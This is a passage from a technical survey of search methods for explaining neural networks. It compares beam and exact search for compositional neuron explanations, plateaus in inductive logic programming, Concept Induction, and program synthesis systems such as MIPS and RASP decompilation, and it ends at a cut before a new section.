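The 10–40% range given in the previous section comes from the paper's abstract and includes ties, but a formula that ties with the best score is optimal by the paper's definition. Without the ties, the range is about 7% to 28%.

The result also holds for a broader range of strong activations than the top 0.5%. When La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the DenseNet comparison on 50 neurons using this broader range, 33% of the explanations differed. Only 6% of those were ties, so beam search scored strictly worse for about 31% of neurons.

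The paper's appendix lists the first nine disagreements between exact search and beam search in each of three networks. In 11 of these 27 pairs, the best formula has the form "(A OR B) AND C". Beam search never returned that form in any of the 27. For one AlexNet neuron, exact search found "(yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor", with an IoU of 0.053, and beam search found "(floor AND yellow) OR ballroom", with an IoU of 0.043. Beam search probably missed the better formula because "yellow OR airport terminal" covers much besides floors, so it scores badly alone and drops out of the beam. Beam search can still reach "floor AND yellow", but it can attach only one concept at a time, and adding floors in airport terminals would take two. It therefore adds a whole scene, "ballroom", instead.

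### Small gains in score, larger changes in meaning

When beam search misses the best formula, the one it finds usually scores almost as well. On ResNet, the mean IoU is 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for exact search. (An earlier version of the paper gives 0.077 and 0.083, with 8% of explanations differing.) These averages seem to cover only the neurons where the two searches disagree, since the nine ResNet pairs in the appendix have similar averages, 0.073 and 0.076. If so, the mean gain over the whole layer would be less than 0.0004.

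At the usual cut-off of 0.04, both formulas pass in 16 of the 27 printed pairs and both fail in the other 11, so replacing beam search's formula with the best one would not change any neuron's status. Beam search missed the best formula for these neurons, but it found an acceptable one whenever one existed. The 11 failures suggest that many of the disagreements in AlexNet and DenseNet concern neurons that no formula in the language describes well.

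A small gain in IoU can still change the meaning of an explanation. In the tables and sinks example, La Rosa and Gilpin consider beam search's "(table OR sink) AND white" close enough to the exact "(white AND table) OR sink" to count as faithful, but the scores provide some evidence against the beam search formula. The exact formula covers everything the beam search formula does, plus non-white sinks. Adding these raises the IoU from 0.036 to 0.040, which is possible only if they contain more than one firing pixel for every 25 non-firing ones. The neuron therefore fires on at least 3.8% of non-white sink pixels, over seven times its average rate of 0.5%. "White" is probably wrong as a condition on sinks, so someone relying on the beam search label would wrongly expect the neuron not to fire on steel sinks.

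Other changes look less like improvements. For one ResNet neuron, beam search finds "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", which scores 0.0687, and exact search finds "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", which scores 0.0691. Most people would find the first explanation easier to believe. If they are right, exact search has replaced a sensible explanation with a worse one that scores slightly higher.

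Such small differences also depend on where the labels come from. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin explained the same network with several sets of labels for the same images. In one range of activations, the mean IoU was 0.152 with human labels and between 0.107 and 0.187 with four automatic alternatives. This spread of 0.08 is about 20 times the gain from exact search on ResNet. The comparison is rough because the datasets and activation ranges differ, but it suggests that changing the labels could easily change which formula is best.

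### Clauses that the data never tests

For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The exclusion affects only the flowers, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both labels for whole scenes and no image in Broden has both. The formula also seems to mean that the neuron doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the data contain no evidence about that. La Rosa and Gilpin call this part of the explanation "unverified".

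Exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the dining room exclusion only to flower, where there is evidence for it. The two formulas cover exactly the same locations in Broden, so they have the same IoU. They would give different results on a picture of a dining room with a ball pit.

La Rosa and Gilpin present this as a case where exact search corrects beam search, which can't revise its earlier choices. But their guarantee covers only the score, and here the scores are equal. The published algorithm replaces its current best formula only when another has a strictly higher IoU, so among tied formulas it returns the one it scores first. It rejects an AND NOT that has no effect, such as "cat AND NOT dog" when the two never overlap, but the ball pit formula passes that check because the exclusion affects flowers.

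Some unverified clauses are harmless. For another neuron, beam search returns "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and exact search returns "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent", again with equal scores. The formulas differ only for a pixel that shows both tent and sky, which hardly makes sense. By contrast, a dining room with a ball pit is unusual but possible, so that clause makes a real prediction without any support. The program already stores a table of which concepts overlap, and could use it to flag unverified clauses from either search.

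### What "optimal" covers

The ICML version of the abstract limits the claim of optimality to "the entire state space spanned by the adopted assumptions". La Rosa and Gilpin take two of these assumptions from earlier work: each concept appears at most once, and a formula grows by one concept at a time. Both searches follow these rules, so the 7–28% figure covers only formulas that beam search could have built with better choices.

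With two concepts, the rules exclude very little. They allow "A OR B", "A AND B", "A AND NOT B" and "B AND NOT A". Among combinations that don't cover places where both concepts are absent, the only one missing is "A or B but not both". A neuron that fires for red things and for cars, but not for red cars, has this pattern.

With three concepts, the rules exclude most patterns. Three concepts can be combined in 109 ways such that each one matters and the formula never covers a place where all three are absent. The language can express 23 of them. One of the missing patterns is "at least two of A, B and C", which seems natural for a neuron to compute, since neurons add up evidence from their inputs.

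No formula of this kind can express "at least two of three", however long it is, because the last concept in such a formula can always determine the result alone. If the formula ends in "OR sink", the presence of a sink makes it true. If it ends in "AND white", the absence of white makes it false, and if it ends in "AND NOT blue", the presence of blue makes it false. In "at least two of three", no single concept can determine the result.

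Mathematicians have studied almost the same class of formulas. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that every formula built in this way is a weighted vote, in which each concept has a weight and the formula is true when the weights of the concepts present add up to more than a threshold $t$. For "(white AND table) OR sink", the weights could be 1 for white, 1 for table and 2 for sink, with a threshold of 1.5.

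This gives a quick way to show that "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", the form of the tables and beds example in the previous section, is inexpressible. Call the weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The formula is true when only A and B are present and when only C and D are, so

$$a+b>t \quad\text{and}\quad c+d>t, \quad\text{which gives}\quad a+b+c+d>2t.$$

It is false when only A and C are present and when only B and D are, so

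$$a+c\le t \quad\text{and}\quad b+d\le t, \quad\text{which gives}\quad a+b+c+d\le 2t.$$

Both can't be true, so no weights work. The same argument rules out "A or B but not both".

Dropping only one of the two rules helps only in part. If formulas could join compound parts, they could express "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". But "A or B but not both" would also require repeating a concept, as in "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)". Another option is to add "but not both" as a fourth connective. This connective never covers a place where both concepts are absent, so by La Rosa and Gilpin's account the algorithm could stay as it is, but someone would have to derive new limits for the connective. Their slides list relaxing the one-concept-at-a-time rule as future work. Relaxing it would enlarge the search space and make the limits harder to keep tight, and the search already takes an hour and a half per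 neuron.

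## Inductive logic programming: when the score gives no guidance

The formulas in the last two sections describe one location at a time. They can express that a pixel is white and belongs to a table, but not that the table stands next to something red. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules that relate several objects, so its hypothesis languages are richer and harder to search. In ILP, the score often can't guide the search because a promising partial rule scores exactly the same as a useless one.

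### Learning rules from examples

An ILP system starts with positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, a collection of facts and definitions that the rules may use. Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton, in a survey of a decade of ILP research, give the example of learning to find the last letter of a word from three cases: "inductive" gives "e", "logic" gives "c" and "programming" gives "g". The background knowledge defines the head of a list (its first element) and the tail (everything after the head). From these, a system can learn a program with two rules:

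- B is the last element of A if B is the head of A and the tail of A is empty.
- B is the last element of A if B is the last element of the tail of A.

Because the second rule refers to the relation it defines, the program works for words of any length.

Most ILP systems order their hypotheses by generality. One rule is more general than another if it covers everything the other covers. Adding a condition to a rule never makes it cover more, so if a rule misses a positive example, every version with extra conditions misses it too. Adding a rule to a program never makes the program cover less, so if a program covers a negative example, every program that adds rules to it also covers that example. The system can discard these longer rules and larger programs without testing them.

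Top-down systems start with a rule that covers everything and add conditions. The best-known is FOIL, which Quinlan (1990) introduced in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Score every condition that could come next, and add the best.
3. Repeat step 2 until the rule covers no negative examples.
4. Set aside the positive examples that the rule covers, and start a new rule for the rest.
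5. Stop when no positive examples remain.

The score in step 2 counts bindings, which are ways of filling in the rule's variables. Suppose the rule has $p$ positive and $n$ negative bindings before the new condition, and $p'$ and $n'$ after it. If $k$ of the original positive bindings survive, then the gain in bits, as Quinlan and Cameron-Jones define it in *Induction of Logic Programs*, is

$$k\left(\log_2\frac{p'}{p'+n'}-\log_2\frac{p}{p+n}\right).$$

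In their example, FOIL learns a definition of "A is a member of list B" from 10 positive and 11 negative pairs. The condition "A is the head of B" keeps six positive pairs and no negative ones, so its gain is $6\times\log_2 2.1$, or about 6.4 bits.

FOIL saves a few checkpoints where another condition was nearly as good as the one it chose, and returns to one if it can't finish a rule. Once it has an acceptable rule, it doesn't go back to search for a better one. Its search is therefore neither complete nor optimal.

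Progol, another classic system, limits the search by starting from a single positive example. It gathers what the background knowledge implies about that example into one very long rule, the bottom clause. It then searches the rules between the empty rule and the bottom clause, in effect choosing which conditions to keep. Thirty conditions allow about a billion combinations. Progol searches them with A*, a method that always extends the candidate it estimates to be most promising.

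Both systems build a program one rule at a time, and even a perfect search for each rule doesn't guarantee the best program. Suppose there are six positive examples and three rules that cover no negatives. Rule A covers examples 2, 3, 4 and 5, rule B covers 1, 2 and 3, and rule C covers 4, 5 and 6. The best program is B and C. A learner that starts with the best single rule chooses A, then needs B to cover example 1 and C to cover example 6, so it ends with three rules instead of two.

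Recursive programs are harder still. In the last-letter program, the second rule is useless without the first. Cropper and colleagues note that FOIL struggles with such programs because it learns each rule separately.

### A plateau worked by hand

Suppose the right rule is "X links to Y, Y links to Z, and Z is red". There are four positive and four negative examples, and every object has exactly one outgoing link.

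| Conditions so far | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Gain from the last condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | |
| X links to Y | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| X links to Y, Y links to Z | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| X links to Y, Y links to Z, Z is red | 4 | 0 | 4 bits |

The first two conditions are necessary, but neither separates the positives from the negatives. Suppose that "X is round" happens to hold for three positives and two negatives. Its gain is 0.8 bits, so a greedy learner adds it and loses one positive. The learner cannot tell from the scores that "X links to Y" was the better choice.

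A plateau is a stretch of the search where all the relevant candidates have the same score. In the four-location example for beam search, the two concepts in the best formula scored worse than competing concepts, and a better estimate of what each could lead to would have kept them in the beam. On a plateau, however, the examples covered so far contain no information about which condition will prove useful.

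A* has the same problem. Alphonse and Osmani (2007) explain in *On the connection between the phase transition of the covering test* that when every candidate has the same value, a best-first search like A* becomes breadth-first and tries all the short rules before any longer ones. It would eventually find the right rule, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the rule's length, so it often runs out of memory first.

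One remedy is lookahead, which scores several conditions together. In the example, it has to score three at once, because adding only two links still gives no gain. With 50 possible conditions at each step, the search has to score about 125,000 combinations instead of 50 single conditions. A wider plateau needs a longer lookahead, so the number of combinations rises quickly.

FOIL also has a remedy that takes less computation, called determinate literals. A determinate literal is a condition that introduces a new object and leaves no choice about which one, because each positive binding has exactly one continuation and each negative binding has at most one. FOIL adds these literals even if they have no gain, and removes the unnecessary ones later. Both links in the example are determinate, so FOIL would add them and then find "Z is red". If every object had two outgoing links, the gain would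 still be zero but the links would no longer be determinate, so FOIL would again have no basis for adding them.

The same thing happens in a family tree that Richards and Mooney (1992) use in *Learning Relations by Pathfinding*. Christopher is Colin's grandparent but not Arthur's. No single condition separates the two cases, since Colin and Arthur both have parents, and neither is married or has children. The grandparent rule needs two parent relations at once, and neither relation is determinate, because every child in the tree has two parents and every parent has two children.

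Richards and Mooney solve this by treating the facts as a graph. Their program searches outward from Christopher and from Colin until the two searches meet, then turns the connecting path into conditions. In a test on twelve family relations, their learner found a completely correct theory from somewhat more than 120 training examples. Without pathfinding, it levelled off short of perfect accuracy. But the method assumes that a short path connects the objects in the example, so it has nothing to connect in the red example, where the rule starts from X alone.

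### Where every learner failed

Plateaus can cover much of a search space, and a simple count shows why. Take artificial examples that each contain $L$ objects and a number of relations, with every relation holding for 100 randomly chosen pairs of objects. A rule has four variables and $m$ conditions, each about a different relation. There are $L^4$ ways to fill in the variables, and each condition holds with a probability of $100/L^2$, so the expected number of ways to satisfy the whole rule is roughly

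$$L^4\left(\frac{100}{L^2}\right)^m.$$

With 20 objects, this gives 156 for a rule with five conditions, 0.15 for ten and 0.00015 for fifteen. Short rules therefore cover almost every example, positive or negative, and long rules cover almost none. The change happens over a narrow range of lengths, and researchers call it a phase transition by analogy with water freezing. Coverage is informative to a learner only within that range.

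Giordana, Saitta, Sebag and Botta studied how the phase transition affects learning in *Analyzing Relational Learning in the Phase Transition Framework* (2000) and, more fully, in *Relational Learning as Search in a Critical Region* (2003). They generated 451 artificial problems of the kind just described, with hidden rules of 5 to about 30 conditions and examples of 12 to about 40 objects. The problems were spread evenly across the transition and the regions on either side of it. Each had 100 positive and 100 negative training examples and a test set of the same size. Far from the transition, random examples would have been nearly all positive or nearly all negative, so the generator altered some of them to keep the numbers equal.

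According to Alphonse and Osmani, the learners were FOIL, Progol, G-Net and Smart+, though the 2003 paper's abstract mentions only three. The learners returned rules in or near the transition wherever the hidden rule lay. They all failed in one region, where the learned programs were no more accurate than random guesses. This region began in the transition and extended into the start of the area where rules cover almost nothing.

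Longer hidden rules were sometimes easier to learn than shorter ones, and the formula suggests a likely reason. If the hidden rule has 25 conditions and there are 20 objects, any 12 of the conditions cover every positive example and only about 1% of random negatives, so the learner has a huge number of good approximations to find. A hidden rule with ten conditions has far fewer good approximations, because any five of them would cover almost every negative.

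### Alphonse and Osmani's reply

Alphonse and Osmani accepted that learners like FOIL fail on plateaus, and their own tests gave a worse result. They ran FOIL's method on a sample of the same problems but allowed each relation only once per rule, which restricted the search to the space where the transition occurs. FOIL failed on every problem in the sample, on both sides of the transition. On eight problems where long rules cover almost nothing, its accuracy was between 46% and 58%, and it returned between 36 and 91 rules when the right answer was a single rule.

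But they objected to the conclusion that every learner must fail. The learners in the original experiments generate conditions without looking at the examples, which they use only to score the results. A data-driven learner uses the examples to decide which conditions to try. The most helpful examples are near-misses, negatives that differ from a positive in one relevant respect. In the red example, a near-miss would be identical to a positive except that Z is blue. Any rule that covers the positive and rejects the near-miss has to mention Z's colour, so the learner can add that condition without using the score.

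To test this, Alphonse and Osmani changed some of the negative examples in each problem into near-misses, one for every condition in the hidden rule. PROPAL, a data-driven learner, then recovered the exact rule every time. It took under 20 minutes for most rules with up to 14 conditions and several hours for the hardest. FOIL still failed on every problem with the same examples, because the near-misses didn't change the average scores.

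This shows that a learner can succeed close to the transition. It doesn't show that PROPAL could have solved the original problems, because the program that made the near-misses used the hidden rule, which a learner wouldn't have.

Researchers who study a neural network are in a better position, because they can run it on any input. They can take an image that makes a neuron fire, change one thing at a time and see which changes stop it. This gives them near-misses even when they don't know the rule. Mu and Andreas took a small step in this direction when they edited images of water and igloos. The approach works best when the rule is a single list of necessary conditions. If an image contains two objects and either is enough to make the neuron fire, removing one changes nothing.

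In a later paper, *Empirical Study of Relational Learning Algorithms in the Phase Transition Framework* (2009), Alphonse and Osmani generated random examples with no hidden rule behind them and tested whether any rule fit them all. In a space of 1,024 rules, there was an even chance that some rule would fit four positive and four negative examples perfectly. In a space of 32,768 rules, there was an even chance with about five of each. A perfect fit to a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right, and it gets weaker as the space of rules grows. Alphonse and Osmani could not extend the experiment to about two million rules because their complete solver couldn't search that many.

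### Solvers that restore the guarantee

Newer ILP systems often use a general-purpose solver for the search. They describe the whole learning problem in logic, including which programs the language allows, and the solver searches for a program that satisfies the description. Cropper and colleagues call these meta-level systems. They list optimality as a feature of the newer systems but not the older ones, in a comparison they admit is greatly simplified.

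Popper, whose guarantee to find the smallest solution came up earlier, repeats three steps:

1. **Generate:** ask the solver for a program that no constraint rules out, starting with the smallest.
2. **Test:** check the program against the examples. If it gets them all right, return it.
3. **Constrain:** work out from the failure which other programs must also fail, and rule them out.

The third step uses the order of generality. In the red example, the program "X links to Y" covers negative examples, so Popper rules out every program that contains this rule. If a program misses a positive example, Popper rules out all more specific versions of it. Popper never discards a program because of a low score, so a plateau in the score can't misdirect its search.

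The plateau still slows the search. Popper can't rule out longer versions of "X links to Y", because one of them is correct, and it may have to try many others before reaching that one. In the worst case, the constraints rule out few programs, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

ILASP3, a system that learns programs for the same kind of solver, first lists every individual rule that the language allows, then uses the solver to find the best set of rules. If the set fails on an example, ILASP3 finds the reason, adds a constraint that any successful set must meet, and runs the solver again. Because it chooses the rules together, it avoids the error in the six-example problem, where taking the best single rule first led to a longer program.

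Writing out all the rules in advance takes a lot of computation. With 50 possible conditions and at most five per rule, the solver has about 2.4 million rules before it starts to combine them. Popper avoids this step. Cropper and colleagues report that meta-level systems can have difficulty with rich domains and long rules, because the description they give to the solver becomes very large.

The guarantee also depends on limits the user sets, such as which relations a rule may use and how many variables it may have. If the red example allowed only two variables, X and Y, a complete search would correctly report that no solution exists. Popper is also hard to apply to neurons, because it accepts only a program that gets every example right, and a neuron's firing rarely matches any readable rule exactly. A search for the best imperfect rule has to keep going after it finds a good one, and it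 can no longer discard a whole family of programs because of a single wrong example.

### Rules over a network's filters

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) learns rules about how a network's convolutional filters lead to its decisions. Each filter responds to one pattern across the whole image. ERIC counts a filter as on if its total activation for an image is above its average for the training images. It then fits decision trees that predict the network's output from which filters are on, and turns each path through a tree into a rule.

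Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16, an image network, to tell three kinds of road scene apart, and repeated this for ten combinations of scenes. They named filters by looking at the images that activated them most. One rule using these names classifies a scene as a street if it has a crowd and no grass. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules about 33 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer reached 89.4% accuracy on validation images, compared with 94.8% for the network.

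Across the ten combinations, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, with gaps ranging from 0.1 to 20.8 points. The rules didn't fully reproduce the network even for the three-scene combination with the smallest gap. The network got 95.0% of its training images for those scenes right and the rules got 85.0%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a tenth of those images.

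Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the language, since reducing a filter to on or off discards how strongly it responds. Some may come from the search, because a decision tree picks the single filter that best separates the classes and so can meet the same plateaus as FOIL. Alphonse and Osmani illustrate this with "A or B but not both", where A and B each cover as many negatives as positives on their own. If two filters determined a scene this way, the score would not favor choosing either one. An exact search for the best tree of the same size would show how much accuracy the greedy choices lose, but Townsend and colleagues did not run one.

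ERIC's search also becomes difficult when the rules span several layers, because each filter in one layer needs its own rules in terms of the previous layer. Townsend and colleagues had to make the trees stop branching once a branch held less than 10% of its parent's examples, instead of 1%. The program still grew exponentially with the number of layers, and its accuracy fell.

NeSyFOLD, a later system, also turns filters into on-off values, but replaces the decision tree with a learner that produces general rules with exceptions. This can make the rules shorter and easier to read. The learner still searches greedily, so shorter rules don't show that it has found the best ones.

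### Concept Induction

Concept Induction uses the vocabulary of an ontology, a formal hierarchy of classes and the relations between them, to describe what makes a neuron fire. Images that strongly activate the neuron are positive examples, and those that weakly activate it are negative examples. The method searches for a class expression, such as "images that contain a vehicle and no building", that covers the positives and excludes the negatives. This is close to ILP, with the ontology as background knowledge.

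The usual search program is CELOE, part of the DL-Learner toolkit. CELOE refines class expressions step by step and checks each against the ontology, which takes a lot of logical reasoning. In 2019, Sarker and Hitzler developed a faster alternative, ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals). Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, note that ECII searches a more restricted space. ECII cannot produce an expression outside that space, however long it runs, whereas CELOE might find it given enough time.

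Dalal and colleagues made these trade-offs in their own November 2026 study of what networks trained on photographs of crops and weeds respond to in small patches of background. They examined four networks at three depths, using five datasets and patches from five positions in the image. For each patch, they took up to 338 measurements of properties such as texture and edges, sorted each measurement into ranges, and entered the ranges in an ontology.

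They then ran CELOE for at most 60 seconds on each combination of neuron and type of measurement, and kept only the top-ranked expression. An expression passed if the neuron fired significantly more for new patches that matched the expression than for those that didn't, and the difference was at least medium-sized.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Combinations of neuron and measurement type | 105,000 |
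| CELOE returned an expression | 77,027 |
| The expression could go through the statistical test | 48,013 |
| The expression passed | 13,164 |

The study reports a success rate of 27.4% of tested expressions, which is 12.5% of all cases. The remaining cases include both neurons that no expression in the language describes and neurons that CELOE might have described with more time. At 60 seconds per case, the whole set could take up to 1,750 hours of computing. Ten minutes per case could take two years on one machine, but rerunning a few hundred of the failures at the longer limit would take far less time and would show how much the limit matters.

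CELOE may have hit a plateau on Zernike moments, a group of 72 measurements of shape. It returned the class "Thing" in all 7,759 runs that gave any answer. "Thing" is the most general class in an ontology and covers every image. The neurons may not respond to these measurements, but a search that starts from the most general class and finds no improvement within a minute would give the same answer.

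The setup ruled out other explanations before CELOE started. Each run used an ontology with only one type of measurement, so no expression could describe a neuron that responds to coarse texture together with sharp edges. Dalal and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet, a language model, which types of measurement were worth testing at which layers, and skipped the rest, so they tested edges and Gabor filters (a measure of fine, directional texture) only in the middle layers.

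This affects their main finding, that 40.2% of tested expressions passed in the middle layers but only 12.0% in the deepest. Edges and Gabor filters had the highest success rates, at 64.5% and 60.9%, so leaving them out of the tests on deeper layers may have widened the gap. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Tamura features, which measure texture as people perceive it, were tested at all three depths, and their success rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%. Deeper layers usually respond to things more abstract than texture, and a language made of texture and edge measurements can't express them.

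## Program synthesis: recovering a program from a network

Some of what networks compute is awkward to express as a formula or a set of rules, and is easier to describe as a short program. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers works through the digits in order and keeps track of a carry. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, usually a list of inputs and the outputs they should produce. To explain a network, researchers take those outputs from the network or one of its parts.

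### Enumerating programs by size

The simplest method generates programs from smallest to largest, tests each on the examples and stops at the first that gets them all right. This search is complete, and it returns the smallest program that fits.

Consider a small language for arithmetic on one input, $x$. An expression can be $x$, the number 1, the negative of an expression, or the sum or product of two expressions. Its size is the number of symbols, so "$x+1$" has size 3. There are two expressions of size 1, and for larger sizes the number is

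$$N(n)=N(n-1)+2\sum_{i=1}^{n-2}N(i)\,N(n-1-i).$$

The first term counts expressions that begin with a minus sign. The second counts the ways to divide the remaining symbols between the two halves of a sum or a product.

| Size | Programs | New functions | New behaviours on inputs 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 26 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 114 | 8 | 4 |
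| Total | 154 | 23 | 17 |

Even a language this small has about 127,000 programs at size 10, but most of them are redundant. The 154 programs up to size 5 compute only 23 different functions, because programs like "$x+1$" and "$1+x$" compute the same function, as do "$x$" and "$x\times 1$".

Many synthesizers use this redundancy to save time. They run each new program on the examples, and if a stored program gives the same outputs, they discard the new one and never build larger programs from it. Two programs that match on all the examples are called observationally equivalent. *EcoSearch* (2024) explains that discarding one of them is safe as far as the examples go, because a program's outputs depend only on the outputs of its parts. Replacing a part with an equivalent one therefore leaves the program's outputs unchanged, so for every program in the language, the search keeps an equivalent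 one of equal or lower cost.

The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside the examples. If the only test inputs are 0 and 1, then $x$ and $x\times x$ give the same outputs, and the search keeps $x$ because it is shorter. If the network squares its input, the search has discarded the right program, and the one it returns gives 2 instead of 4 for an input of 2. The search discards six of the 23 functions this way.

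Testing on the input 2 as well brings back all six, but the problem returns with longer programs. For example, $3x^2$ and $x^3+2x$ agree at 0, 1 and 2, but give 27 and 33 at 3. The search would keep $3x^2$ because it takes fewer symbols.

Another test input can fix this kind of miss even though a longer search can't. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024) describes solvers that alternate between searching for a candidate program, which they check only on the current examples, and using a logical verifier to look for an input where the candidate fails. Any such input becomes a new example. Researchers studying a network rarely have a verifier that covers every possible input, so they usually have to rely on a sample.

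Merging is also harder for programs with loops or local variables. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) points out that a fragment such as "$a+1$" has no output until the surrounding program assigns a value to $a$, so the search can't compare it with other fragments.

### Which shortcuts keep the search complete

Types separate expressions into kinds, such as numbers and true-or-false values, and allow only combinations that make sense. The search stays complete if the types exclude only programs that could not run. But if the user declares a type too narrowly, the right program cannot be written.

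A search can use constraints to rule out a whole family of programs before completing any of them. *Automating Pruning in Top-Down Enumeration for Program Synthesis Problems with Monotonic Semantics* (2024) gives the example of a program that sets $x$ to 0 and then sets $y$ to something not yet chosen. If the specification requires $x$ to end at 7, no choice of $y$ can satisfy it, so the search discards every completion. The method calculates a range that contains every possible result, much as La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search calculates an upper limit on IoU. The search remains complete as long as the range never leaves out a possible result.

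Learned guidance uses a statistical model to decide which programs to try first. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) reports that plain enumeration failed to find the program for one text-editing task within 20 minutes. The paper's system learns from programs that solve some of the examples and prioritizes the operations they use. Changing the order keeps the search complete if every program is still eventually tried, though the first solution found may no longer be the smallest. The search is no longer complete if it discards low-rated programs or asks a language model for a fixed number of candidates. A time limit can have the same effect, because the search may stop before it reaches a program that the model rated as unlikely.

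### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned trained networks into Python programs with a system called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. If $x_i$ is the current item, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output, then

$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i).$$

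MIPS recovers a program as follows:

1. Train networks of various sizes on a task, and look for the smallest that gets every example in a test batch right.
2. Rewrite the network's weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states, group them into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Turn $f$ and $g$ into lookup tables over these labels, and search for a short formula that reproduces each table.
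5. Insert the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

For binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit was the output and the other was the carry. The resulting program adds numbers the way people do on paper.

For whole numbers, MIPS looks for regular spacing. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so it can label them 1, 2, 4 and 5.

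Grouping hidden states can be safer than merging programs. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that if two sequences leave a recurrent network in exactly the same state, the same later inputs will produce the same outputs after either sequence. MIPS groups states that are only close together, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

The formula search in step 4 is small. For whole numbers, MIPS first tries a linear formula, then every formula of up to six symbols, and accepts the first that matches 100 data points. With two variables and no constants, there are only about 65,000 such formulas. For bits, a formula always exists, because it can list the cases where the output is 1. Deciding which bits each cluster stands for is the slow part, because MIPS tries every assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

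### Where MIPS failed

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given examples of the same tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Michaud and colleagues had already removed tasks that their networks couldn't learn, so all 30 of MIPS's failures came after training.

They describe two main causes, both at the stage where MIPS turns hidden states into labels. One is noise, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table for the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. The right formula, $|a|-|b|$, takes only five symbols if the labels have no offset, so it was in the language and short enough for the search to reach, but it could not match the faulty table.

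The other cause is that MIPS's language can describe only discrete states, but the networks used continuous quantities to find the most common number in a sequence.

Michaud and colleagues don't trace every failure, but their results suggest causes for two. MIPS failed to recover a running maximum, although the network stored only one number. MIPS's language has no operation for "the larger of $a$ and $b$", and even twice that value, $a+b+|a-b|$, takes eight symbols, so MIPS probably could not express this program. Another failure may be due to the search. MIPS recovered a program that computes the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) using three bits of state, but it failed for the last four. The same design would need four bits of state, with 21 trillion assignments to try.

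Michaud and colleagues also translated the binary addition program into Dafny, a language that supports formal proofs, and proved it correct for all pairs of ten-bit inputs. The proof applies only to the program and doesn't show that the network adds correctly on every input.

### Decompiling transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to convert because they don't pass through a simple sequence of states. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate a transformer exactly into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and combining what they contain. They then simplify the resulting program.

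The translation gives a separate variable to every path through the network, so the program grows very quickly as layers are added. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. The method uses gradient descent to remove lines that have little effect on the output, and it doesn't have to write out the full program first. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common.

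Another network had learned to copy lists with no repeated items, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. The extracted program first tags each position with the item before it. To output the item after 23, it finds the position tagged 23 and copies the item there, which is 6.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs.

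| Type of task | Network works on longer inputs | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The five failures on networks that worked at all lengths were mainly due to the language. Transformers use layer normalization, which repeatedly rescales activations according to how spread out they are. The translation replaces this with a fixed rescaling, which changed the output too much in these five networks. The method recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not 3. A very similar program should solve the three-deep task, so the language can probably express a solution, but not the one this network uses.

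Huang and colleagues argue that the networks that failed on longer inputs probably had no short program to find. They tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When the program had to match the network only on short inputs, the method succeeded for three of them, so those three did have a short program for the inputs they handled well. For the other three, fixing the rescaling still ruined the output. But gradient descent doesn't try every simplification, so its failure doesn't prove that no short program exists.

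Whether a network can be decompiled can also vary between training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting points on a harder copying task. All ten worked on longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On the most-frequent-character task, ten networks produced seven different pruned graphs but only one program, because the program doesn't record which layer or attention head performs each operation.

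### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

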